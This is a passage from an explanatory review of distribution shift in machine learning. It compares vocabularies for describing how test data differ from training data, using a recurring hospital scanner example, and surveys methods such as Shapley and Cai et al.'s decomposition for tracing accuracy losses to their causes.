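| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

For Llama, the number of active features rose along with the typos while accuracy fell. (The internal workings of the two OpenAI models are not public.) The accuracy drops average almost 16 points, which is surprisingly large for one typo in every twenty words. They cast some doubt on Goel's remark that language models still respond correctly to misspelled queries, though both can be true of different queries.

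These typos may not be "out-of-distribution" for Llama, since spelling mistakes are common on the internet and its training text almost certainly contained many of them. The label has a clear meaning for the small model trained on clean stories, but a much looser one here. Some typos may also remove information needed to answer the question. If a typo turns "million" into "billion", even a careful reader could get the answer wrong.

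The autoencoder has its own reference distribution. The one for Llama was trained on Llama's activations from a collection of chat conversations, not from Llama's training text. The autoencoder may therefore flag a topic as unusual because it was rare in those conversations, even if it was common in Llama's training text.

Even so, this method has an advantage over most uses of the label, because researchers can calculate the score before the model answers. In the experiment with the small model, the score also helped to identify examples from which the model had more to learn. Suresh and colleagues sorted text with typos into ten groups by energy score and trained the model further on one group at a time. Training on groups above the 70th percentile led to a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest group, and reached a comparable loss in two-thirds of the steps.

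More typos go with more active features and lower accuracy, but typos could cause both changes separately. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the score can identify which questions a model will get wrong. A more direct test would calculate the score for questions of similar difficulty, with and without typos, then check whether the model gets higher-scoring questions wrong more often among those with the same number of typos.

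## Vocabularies that say what changed

Several groups of researchers have proposed vocabularies for describing how test data differ from training data. Such a description may have to cover several changes at once. Suppose a hospital trains a program to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. A fixed scanner produced 80% of the training images, and a portable scanner, used at the bedsides of the sickest patients, produced the other 20%. Pneumonia appears in 10% of the fixed scanner's images and 60% of the portable scanner's. The hospital then replaces the fixed scanner with a new one whose images have a finer grain, and staff start using the portable scanner for any patient when there is a queue. The fixed and portable scanners still produce 80% and 20% of the images, but pneumonia now appears in 20% of the images from each. The program starts to make more mistakes.

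"The new X-rays are out-of-distribution" is true, but it would also be true if only the scanner or only the staff's habits had changed. Zhao, who also uses the example of a medical model in a new hospital, thinks the purpose of theory in this area is to make explicit the assumptions that connect the two distributions.

### Stating the scope of a claim

Farquhar and Gal criticize defining out-of-distribution data as any data with a different distribution, because progress on such data may hold only in limited cases. Recognizing blurred dogs and refusing to label a fox can both count as success on out-of-distribution data, but success at one task is little evidence of success at the other. Li, Lu and colleagues found that training a classifier for the second task can even make it worse at the first.

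Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of out-of-distribution data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Familiar examples seem to fit these names. Pixelating ImageNet's test images produces a transformed distribution. The new test set that Recht and colleagues collected for ImageNet has a related distribution, because it comes from a similar source. For a classifier of dogs and cats, pictures of other animals form a complement distribution. Images produced by an image generator form a synthetic distribution.

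The paper also provides a template for presenting the scope of the shifts in a study. A statement of this kind for the experiment in which Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained CLIP only on natural images might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | 57 million captioned web images, filtered to keep natural images; about 2% may be something else |
| Test data | Sketches, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes |
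| Type of shift | Related distribution as regards the objects; complement distribution as regards the style |
| Target data seen in training | None, apart from renditions that the filter missed |
| Result | 17.8% accuracy, compared with 39.6% after training on a random sample of the same size |
| Claim this supports | Up to 57 million images, more photographs do not make up for missing renditions |
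| Left open | Larger training sets, other new styles, and whether the model could flag a new style |

The third row is awkward because the test images show familiar objects in a style that the team had deliberately removed. So naming a type is enough only if researchers also say which attribute of the data they mean.

Language researchers have a more detailed taxonomy called GenBench. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) developed it in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, which reviews 449 papers with 619 experiments. The GenBench "evaluation card" has five entries: the motivation for a test, the type of generalization, and the type, source and locus of the shift. The locus identifies the stages of training and testing between which the data differ.

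The motivation affects what a failure means. Suppose a translation program trained on edited text does badly on internet comments. Someone with a practical motivation learns not to use it there. Someone who wants to know whether the program learned the task as intended, which Hupkes and colleagues call an intrinsic motivation, may take the same result as proof that it didn't. The other two motivations are cognitive (finding out whether the model generalizes as people do) and fairness-related.

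The card would also separate two studies from the previous section that people could easily describe in the same words. Zhao, Tan and colleagues generated all the letter strings for their small models, so they could create a known shift between training and test. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ciphers but had no access to its training text. Their card would put the locus of the shift between pretraining and test, and would presumably give its type as "assumed", which the card offers alongside covariate, label and full shift. The two cards would therefore show that only the first team knew what its models had learned from.

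### Kinds of shift that call for different methods

A classification would be more useful if it helped people choose a remedy. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure two kinds of shift for this purpose. They start with features z that do not determine the right answer, such as the look that a scanner gives its images. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label in each. If S is the set of features found in only one distribution and T the set found in both, then

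D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

where p refers to the training distribution and q to the target. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

In the hospital example, suppose z is the look an image gets from its scanner. The old fixed scanner's look occurs only in training and the new one's only afterwards, so D_div = ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. The portable scanner's look makes up 20% of the images in both periods, but the share of those images showing pneumonia falls from 60% to 20%, so D_cor = ½ × 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.08.

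Real images don't come with a list of such features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which distribution a labelled example came from, then use its learned features to estimate both quantities. They checked the method on handwritten digits whose colour was a clue to the label. As they changed the relation between colour and label, estimated correlation shift rose from 0 to 0.67 while diversity shift stayed at 0. When they made the test digits blue instead, diversity shift was 0.93 and correlation shift was 0.

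The method needs labelled examples from the target, so it can't describe a shift before anyone has collected them. It also balances the classes first, so it would miss a rise in pneumonia during a bad winter. It counts a very rare feature as absent if the feature's estimated density falls below a chosen threshold. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2022), which describes data by attributes such as shape and colour, has a separate category, "low-data drift", for attributes that are rare but not absent. Its other two categories, spurious correlation and unseen data, are close to correlation and diversity shift, which another team was working on at the same time.

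It is less certain whether the distinction helps in choosing a method. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for new environments, and none was consistently better on both kinds of shift. Three methods did better on the four datasets where diversity shift dominates, and two others did better on the three where correlation shift dominates. But most of the differences were small, and the two methods that did better on correlation shift did so only because of the coloured digits. They did no better than ordinary training on the more realistic datasets, which contain photographs of faces and of animals and vehicles.

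The measures also don't show how much harm a shift will do, as Ye and colleagues point out. Diversity shift dominates in Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images with a hospital missing from the training data. All 16 methods scored between 91% and 96% at the new hospital, but some of the models that Miller, Taori and colleagues tested there did no better than chance. Diversity shift is a property of the data, so it can't explain why some models did well and others didn't.

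The measures also do not identify the features that changed. Ye and colleagues found a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet and its replication, but nobody can see this shift by looking at the images. Engstrom and colleagues had to repeat the workers' judgments to discover that noisy selection had made the new images harder.

A similar distinction for text better predicts which method will work. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide the features of a text into semantic features, which vary with the label, and background features, which don't. Giving book reviews to a classifier of film reviews is a background shift, because words such as "beautifully" still indicate praise but "book" replaces "movie". Sending a request for meal vouchers to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because the request belongs to a new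 class.

The distinction matters for detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence. If background features are unrelated to the label and independent of the semantic features, then

p(y|x) ∝ p(semantic features|y) × p(y)

The background features cancel out, so an ideal classifier's confidence contains no information about them. A language model estimates the probability of the whole text, so its estimate also depends on the background. Arora and colleagues therefore predicted that confidence would be better at detecting semantic shifts and the language model better at detecting background shifts.

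| Test texts | Shift | Comparisons where the expected detector did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary datasets | Semantic | 2 of 2 |
| Ordinary datasets | Background | 11 of 12 |
| Texts designed to be difficult | Semantic | 3 of 3 |
| Texts designed to be difficult | Background | 1 of 5 |

The prediction held for ordinary texts but often failed for the difficult ones. In one difficult set, each example contained the phrase "and true is true" five times. The language model gave these texts a higher probability than normal ones, so the detector ranked them as less unusual.

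Even if we correctly predict how well a detector will work, we learn little about whether the classifier will fail. Given a random film review and a random review of a business, the language model ranked the business review as more unusual almost 99% of the time. Yet the classifier, trained on film reviews, was slightly more accurate on the business reviews (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%). Across the 12 ordinary background shifts, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 22.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.9.

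### Naming the mechanism that changed

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, keep "out-of-distribution" as a name for a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. A change during ongoing interaction is "non-stationarity". Since neither term indicates what changed, the taxonomy adds that separately. It splits the probability of one step of interaction into five factors:

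p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A robot may start in a different place, use a different camera, run on hardware that rounds its calculations, move on a slippery floor, or receive rewards for something else. Each of these changes a different factor. For example, a different starting place changes p(s) at the beginning of an episode.

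Only a change in the process that generates the data counts as a shift. If obstacles always move one square per step, the scene changes but there is no shift, because the dynamics stay the same. If the obstacles start to move two squares per step, the dynamics have shifted. An agent that reaches new places because it has learned to act better hasn't caused a shift either, although the distribution of states it visits has changed.

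The data an agent receives may not show the source of a shift. In an example from the paper, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now mirrors the scene, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. It can't detect either change from its observations until it moves. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source to future work, so their taxonomy mainly suits experiments in which researchers made the change themselves.

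The ranking of learning methods depended on which component changed, both in published benchmarks and in the review's own experiments in a simple grid world, and no method was best in every case. None of the reviewed studies tested a change in the observation mechanism or in how the agent's policy runs on a machine, so a method that passed their tests might still fail with a new camera.

A causal description also names mechanisms, but whoever writes it chooses them to fit the case. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) represents shifts with graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects. An "environment" variable has an arrow to whatever differs between settings. The idea goes back at least to Storkey's 2009 causal diagrams of dataset shift.

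For the hospital, the graph would show that illness affects the lungs, that the lungs and the scanner together determine the image, and that the severity of the illness influenced which scanner staff used. The environment variable has arrows to how the fixed scanner produces images and to the staff's choice of scanner, but not to the effect of pneumonia on the lungs, which has not changed.

This description suggests two experiments. The hospital could X-ray the same dummy chest on the old and new fixed scanners to see how the images differ. To study the staff's habits, it could compare the program's mistakes on images the portable scanner took before and after the change, since that scanner is still the same.

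It also suggests why those images cause errors. Pneumonia is now rarer among them, so a faint shadow is weaker evidence of it, just as a vague upright shape was weaker evidence of a pedestrian in the quiet country. A program that learned the old relation will predict pneumonia too often. Re-weighting the old portable images could correct this, but it can't supply images from a fixed scanner that the hospital didn't yet have.

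The weakness of the causal version is that somebody has to know how the hospital works. A spreadsheet of images and diagnoses does not record why a nurse fetched the portable scanner, and several causal graphs often fit the same data. People who rely on a wrong graph can choose the wrong remedy, and be more confident in it than if they had only called the data "out-of-distribution".

### The scanner in each vocabulary

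The different descriptions of the hospital's problem have different gaps.

| Vocabulary | Description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and Gal's types | A related distribution | Which of the two changes happened |
| Diversity and correlation shift | 0.8 and 0.08 | What changed in the images, why, and whether the program relies on it |
| Background and semantic shift | Background shift: new grain, no new diseases | The link between the portable scanner and pneumonia |
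| GenBench's card, adapted to images | A practical test in a new domain, with a naturally occurring shift between training and test | How the new domain differs from the old |
| Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy | Out-of-distribution regime, changed observation mechanism | That the mechanism changed in two ways |
| Causal description | A new way of producing images and a new way of choosing patients for the portable scanner | How large each change is |

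The third row has a gap because Arora and colleagues define background features as unrelated to the label. In the training data, however, the portable scanner's look was a good clue to pneumonia, so by their definition it would have to count as a semantic feature, although it has nothing to do with the disease itself. They acknowledge that their strict division is a simplification. It works least well for shortcuts, where an object's surroundings are informative in training and misleading later.

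In the fifth row, the state is the patient and the observation is the X-ray. The new machine and the new habits both affect which image a given patient produces, so both count as changes to p(o|s). The hospital could separate them by treating the choice of scanner as part of the state. As with the other schemes, the classification depends on how people set up the problem.

None of the descriptions tells the hospital how many of the extra mistakes come from each change, which takes further measurement.

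### More names or better explanations?

A sceptic could say that taxonomies replace one label with many and explain no more than before. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 might receive a picture from CIFAR-100, a collection in a similar style with different classes. This case can be given four names, which all amount to saying that the classifier never learned the class. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Calibration* calls it concept shift, and *ImageNet-OOD* would call it semantic shift. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) has a category called "Near OoD" for pictures that look similar but mean something different. Farquhar and Gal would presumably call it a complement distribution.

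The categories can also be too coarse. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) classifies both a change of sensor and an attacker's deliberate alterations as covariate shift, and argues that differences within a type matter because the risks and remedies differ. Long and colleagues found with their graded test images that the degree of change matters too.

Guerin et al. (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging a safety monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, whatever the type of input. They found that a monitor that detects out-of-distribution data well can give a false impression of safety. A hospital that wants to know which diagnoses to double-check may therefore benefit more from a monitor tested on how well it catches mistakes than from the correct name for the shift in its data.

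These objections are strongest against names that people attach after a failure without investigating further. A type is more useful than the bare label if it predicts which method will work or which experiment will reveal the cause. Arora and colleagues' distinction passed such a test on ordinary texts, and the rankings in Wibowo and colleagues' grid world show that robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to robustness to another. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) likewise found that detectors performed inconsistently across five types of shift. For corrupted images, it also scores detection of the corruption separately from detection of the resulting mistakes, which shows whether a detector flags images that the classifier handles correctly.

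Researchers use some of these terms. Work on detection commonly distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift. Hupkes and colleagues published their taxonomy in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and provide an online tool for making the cards. However, they classified the 619 experiments themselves, so the classification doesn't show that others use the scheme.

Researchers show little sign of agreeing on a single vocabulary. Mukhoti and colleagues and *Expecting The Unexpected* each introduced their own categories the year after Farquhar and Gal's paper. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of models that add up the effects of single variables and pairs of variables, distinguishes sampling that leaves out part of the population's range from sampling that covers all of it in distorted proportions. In June 2026, Wibowo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning researchers still defined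 distributional shift inconsistently and called methods robust to it after testing only a few particular changes.

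## Methods that trace a change in performance to its causes

One can calculate how much each change in the data contributed to a model's extra mistakes, instead of calling the new data out-of-distribution. Suppose a hospital has a program that predicts which patients will need further treatment within a month. When the hospital tested it, 80% of the patients were young and 20% old. The program was wrong for 10% of the young patients and 30% of the old ones, or 14% overall. A year later, half of the patients are old. The program is still wrong for 10% of the young patients but is wrong for 40% of the old ones, so its overall error rate is 25%.

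The overall error rate rose by 11 points, from 14% to 25%, and both the mix of patients and the error rates within the groups changed. To separate the two effects, we can change one at a time. If we change the mix first, the overall rate rises to 20%, so the mix accounts for 6 points and the rates within the groups for the other 5. But if we change the rates within the groups first, the overall rate rises only to 16%, so they account for 2 points and the mix for 9.

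The two orders differ in how they assign 3 points that neither change would have caused alone. The share of old patients rose by 30 points and their error rate by 10, and 0.3 × 10 = 3. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, averages over all possible orders. It therefore splits the 3 points equally, which gives 7.5 points to the mix and 3.5 to the rates. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't predict how much a repair would help. If the hospital restored the earlier error rates and kept the new mix of patients, the overall error rate would fall from 25% to 20%, which is 5 points rather than 3.5.

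Economists have made similar calculations since the 1970s. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) cites the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits an income gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics, such as schooling, and a part due to differences in how those characteristics relate to income.

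### Comparing the inputs that both distributions share

Real patients differ in much more than age group, and some kinds of patient may appear only before or only after the change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing P and Q on the inputs they have in common. They define a shared distribution S with density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

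which is high only where p and q are both high. Let r_P(x) be the model's average loss on cases from P with input x, and r_Q(x) the same for Q. The change in risk is then a sum of three terms:

R_Q − R_P = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

The first term is the effect of changing the inputs from P to S under the old losses. The middle term is the effect of changing the losses with the inputs fixed at S. The last term is the effect of changing the inputs from S to Q under the new losses. In the hospital example, S is 68% young and 32% old, and the terms are 2.3, 3.2 and 5.5 points. Changes in the inputs therefore account for 7.8 points and changes in the rates for 3.2, which is close to the Shapley result.

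Engineers can avoid estimating p and q directly by training a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a case came from P or Q, using equal numbers of each. They then weight each case by the predicted probability that it came from the other distribution. A young patient from the original test gets a weight of 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 38%, and an old one gets 71%. The weighted averages of the losses estimate the model's performance on S. This requires labelled cases from both distributions, though many fewer from Q than are needed to train a new model.

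Cai and colleagues link each term to a remedy.

| Large term | What it suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| From P to S | Hard cases that were already in the training data have become more common | Re-weight the training data |
| Losses on S | The same inputs now go with different answers | Record more variables, or label new cases and retrain |
| From S to Q | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or missing in training | Collect and label such cases |

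They tested the method on census data, using models that predict whether someone has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was right about 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had left out education, which is higher in Maryland and affects employment. As with the two towns that didn't record smoking, the missing variable made the relation between input and label differ between the states. The method attributed 6.3 points of the roughly 8.4-point drop in accuracy to that difference, with a standard error of about 1 point. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

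Another test used a model trained only on people aged 25 or under to make predictions for people of all ages. The method attributed almost the whole drop in performance, 17.2 points, to inputs that were rare or missing in training. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

A third test, in which young people were merely over-represented in the training data, shows the limits of the table. The step from P to S accounted for 2.0 points and the step from S to Q for 5.2. Going by the largest term would have meant collecting new data, but re-weighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The distinction between changed inputs and a changed relation is more reliable, at least where the inputs overlap.

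### When the inputs barely overlap

Suppose the hospital tested its program only on adults and then starts using it for children too. The program's error rate is still 10% for adults but is 40% for children, who make up half of the patients. S contains only adults, so the method attributes all 15 extra points to new inputs and none to a changed relation. But there is no earlier error rate for children to compare with, and the same 15 points would appear whether the program had never learned about children or the same symptoms meant something different in children than in adults.

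If the hospital's records didn't include age, the method might attribute the extra mistakes to a changed relation instead, because children and adults with the same symptoms would count as the same input.

The decomposition isn't valid if P and Q have no inputs in common, and it depends on very few cases if they overlap only slightly. For example, if 20 target cases carry nearly all the weight and the model is wrong about 20% of such cases, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the whole change in the first hospital example. Little or no overlap is more likely with detailed inputs, where even a harmless date stamp can separate nearly all the old images from the new ones.

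One solution is to compare the features a network has learned instead of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues did this for networks that classify land use from satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 or later. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a domain adaptation method that learns features from which old and new images are hard to tell apart.

With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, and the method attributed all of this to changes in the features. With DANN, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, of which the method attributed 1.7 to changes in the features and 5.3 to a changed relation between features and labels. DANN had made the old and new images look alike to the network, as intended, but images that looked alike now more often needed different labels. A network that matches lampposts at night to pedestrians by day fails in this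 way. Neither the total drop in accuracy nor the label "out-of-distribution" would have distinguished the two networks.

### Dividing the loss among causal mechanisms

A hospital may want to know more than whether the inputs or the relation changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies the Shapley method to the mechanisms in a causal graph, where a variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. The method re-weights the old cases to estimate how the model would perform if only a given set of mechanisms had changed. It then averages each mechanism's effect over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change. With 3 mechanisms there are 8 possible sets, but with 20 there are over a million, so larger graphs require approximations.

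How much each cause contributes depends on the model as well as the data. Suppose that y equals x plus noise in the old data and 2x plus noise in the new data, while the mean of x rises from 0 to 2 and its variance stays at 1. If a model predicts y as x, its mean squared error rises by 5. By Zhang and colleagues' formulas, 2 of that comes from the change in x and 3 from the change in the relation between x and y. If a model predicts y as 2x, its error falls by 1, because the change in x adds 2 and the new relation removes 3.

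The first of these models captured the old relation exactly, so the change in x alone would not have hurt its performance. The Shapley method still attributes 2 of the 5 points to that change, because larger values of x make the errors larger once the relation has changed.

The method needs a correct causal graph with every variable observed, and the data alone often can't provide one. In an example from the paper, a model predicts y as x/2. When the means of x and y both rise from 0 to 2, the model's mean squared error rises by 1, whether x causes y or y causes x. The mechanism responsible is the one that produces the cause, so it depends on the direction of causation.

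Zhang and colleagues also assume that the mechanisms change independently and that each mechanism's range in the target data lies within its range in the old data. The second assumption is stricter than what Cai and colleagues need. A single new kind of patient violates it, because the old data has no cases of that kind to re-weight.

In a simulated deployment, the team trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and used it at four in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew that age was one cause of the drop in performance. Using only 250 southern patients, the method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to age. When the team added more older Midwestern patients to the training data, performance in the South improved by 10.8% and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better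 than retraining on data from both regions or on the few southern patients alone.

The 29.5% and the 36.6% needn't match, because the attribution concerns the original model and adding data produced a different one.

### Which patients, and which variables

Feng and colleagues do not require a known graph. They first divide the loss among the baseline variables (such as age and sex), the remaining inputs and the outcome. Then they measure how well a hypothetical change in a few variables explains why the loss varies between kinds of patient. This is meant to suggest more specific repairs. For example, if certain diagnoses have become more common because the hospital treats different patients, retraining may help, but if the cause is that doctors record them differently, changing the record-keeping may be better.

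An average can also hide who is affected. If accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, every group of patients may have lost 2 points, or a tenth of the patients may have lost 20 while the rest lost nothing. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT that looks for such groups. The user sets the smallest group size and the smallest loss that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a group that seems to have lost accuracy, then tests the finding on the rest. It does this separately for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If it finds such a group, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the loss.

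Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts readmissions, trained at an academic hospital and transferred to a safety-net hospital (one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay). Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but SHIFT found a group of 42% of the patients for whom it fell by 15.4. For both kinds of change, the number of emergency department visits best explained the loss. The team found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the team corrected this, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss from changes in the inputs.

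In this case, "the new patients are out-of-distribution" would have been misleading as well as vague, since part of the difference was in the data processing. SHIFT identified which variable to look at, but the team had to investigate how the two hospitals had produced it to find the processing difference.

SHIFT's second stage flags a variable if the test fails to rule it out as an explanation. With little data, it may therefore flag variables that have nothing to do with the loss. The first stage can miss harmful changes. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each source, it detected a harmful change in the relation 56% of the time and a harmful change in the inputs 94% of the time. It still did better than two standard tests for shift.

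### What usually changes in tabular data

These methods can be used to study which kind of change does the most harm in practice. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the decomposition by Cai and colleagues in a study of five tabular datasets. Three came from the US census, and the others contained taxi journeys and traffic accidents. The study covered 169 source-target pairs, such as California and Puerto Rico, and compared 22 learning methods in over 86,000 configurations.

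In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between input and label accounted for over half of the loss, according to the main analysis (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%).

| Source and target | Task | Accuracy lost | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Will a taxi ride take 30 minutes or more? | 16.1 points | 100% |
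| California to Puerto Rico | Does a person earn over $50,000? | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Does a person have public health insurance? | 16.5 points | 62% |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Does a person have public health insurance? | 6.4 points | 13% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason. The income dataset records only nine characteristics of each person, and the local economy isn't one of them. With images, the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to choose the label, so the relation is more stable. Findings from image benchmarks therefore may not apply to tables. The accuracy-on-the-line pattern, for example, was weak for many of these shifts. Accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. For a shift in age that the researchers created within California, which left the relation about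 the same, the figure was 84%.

Re-weighting can't do much about a changed relation, and methods designed to be robust to shift didn't consistently help either. Ensembles of decision trees were among the most accurate methods in the new places, but they lost about as much accuracy as the others. They seem to have done well mainly because they fitted the original data better.

Collecting additional data was more effective. The researchers looked for people whose estimated chance of a high income differed between the California and Puerto Rico data, and found them especially among graduates in fields such as management, finance and education. Guessing that language mattered in these jobs, they added a variable for how well a person speaks English. This reduced the loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. The variable made no significant difference when they applied the California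 model to South Dakota, so it is not a general remedy for shift. Labelling 250 people from the affected groups in Puerto Rico also helped more than labelling 250 people at random.

An expanded version from August 2025, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in the relation are still the most common kind, and robust methods still do no better than ordinary ones. Performance depends more on the choice of model and settings than on the details of the robust method.

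These results don't show how often the relation changes in tabular data generally. The original study used economic and traffic data, and its main figure covers only large losses.

A language model's knowledge of the world can also supply missing context. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses a language model to convert each row of a table into numbers that can reflect what the columns mean and added facts about the place, and tests this on 7,650 pairs of source and target. The approach may reduce the harm from a changed relation between inputs and outcome, but it doesn't identify the missing variable.

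### Describing how two datasets differ

The methods described so far need a model, its mistakes and labelled cases from both distributions. Others only compare the datasets and describe the difference in a form people can read. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* looks for a simple rule that makes the old data resemble the new data. For a hospital, such a rule might be "add eight years to each patient's age".

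Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, object that this approach captures only changes in averages, for the whole dataset or for clusters within it, and requires datasets of equal size. For example, it could miss that the ages in a group of patients had become more spread out if their average stayed at 50. They offer several tools instead, including one that shows typical examples that are more common in one dataset than in the other, and one that uses a language model to describe texts by readable attributes.

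A third tool finds the cases in one dataset that do most to change which variables matter for a prediction. If they were removed, each variable would be about as important in one dataset as in the other. The tool needs labels, but it compares many good models rather than relying on one. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) instead describes the difference between two sets of images in words, generating possible explanations and then selecting those that fit best.

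Descriptions like these can give engineers ideas about causes that a table of percentages wouldn't. They don't require the datasets to overlap, and the difference may even be easier to see when there is no overlap. But the difference they describe may not affect the model.

The size of a difference is no better guide to its effect. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures the change in the inputs for eight prediction tasks with a standard statistic that ranges from 0 to 1, averaged over the input variables. The average was 0.86 in three of the tasks, but accuracy fell by 8.7 points in one and rose by 13.1 and 63.4 points in the other two. According to the paper, accuracy can rise when the new data contain more cases from the common classes.

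### Choosing a repair

Finding the cause matters most when the usual repair would do harm. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a faulty sensor that corrupts 80% of the labels in one batch of data. A system that automatically retrains on the latest data would learn from the corrupted labels and perform worse than if it had not retrained.

The proposed system monitors a model and, when performance drops, has a language model suggest possible causes with a probability for each. It then proposes repairs for those causes and tests them on new data. In an example with a model that predicts diabetes, the system assigns a 95% probability to faulty data, 3% to a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and 2% to overfitting. It compares removing impossible values, such as ages over 200, with changing the model's inputs, and keeps whichever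 works better.

Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy, which is low when one cause gets most of the probability. A confident but wrong diagnosis also has low entropy, so the final test is essential. Even that test can mislead if the new data have corrupted labels.

Checking possible causes one at a time can bias the diagnosis, as an example from credit scoring shows. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) deals with credit models that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. It first checks whether a change in the mix of borrowers can explain the decline, then whether covariate shift can, and attributes whatever remains to deterioration of the model itself. For the program at the start of this section, a procedure that begins with the mix would attribute 6 points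 to the mix and 5 to the model, while one that begins with the error rates would attribute only 2 to the model. The remainder would also include the effects of chance and mistakes in the records, so a large remainder is a reason to investigate before replacing the model.

Retraining can also worsen performance where the old model worked. *TRACE* (2026) considers a hospital that replaces its model after the inputs have changed but still needs good results for its original patients. It bounds the change in risk on the old distribution by a sum of terms and links each term to a cause. Large generalization gaps suggest overfitting, a large difference between the two models' outputs suggests unstable retraining, and a large shift term means that the new inputs are far from the old ones. The analysis assumes that the relation between input and label is unchanged, but Liu and colleagues found that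 this relation had changed in most of the large performance losses in their tabular data.

Most of these diagnoses also require cases from where the model is used, and often their correct labels. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* notes that researchers often have no access to such data after a study ends. Unlabelled data are easier to get, but *Explanation Shift* (2023) argues that monitoring a model's inputs and predictions is not enough. The hospital could have predicted the rise from 14% to 20% from its patients' ages alone, but it would have needed their outcomes to discover the other 5 points.
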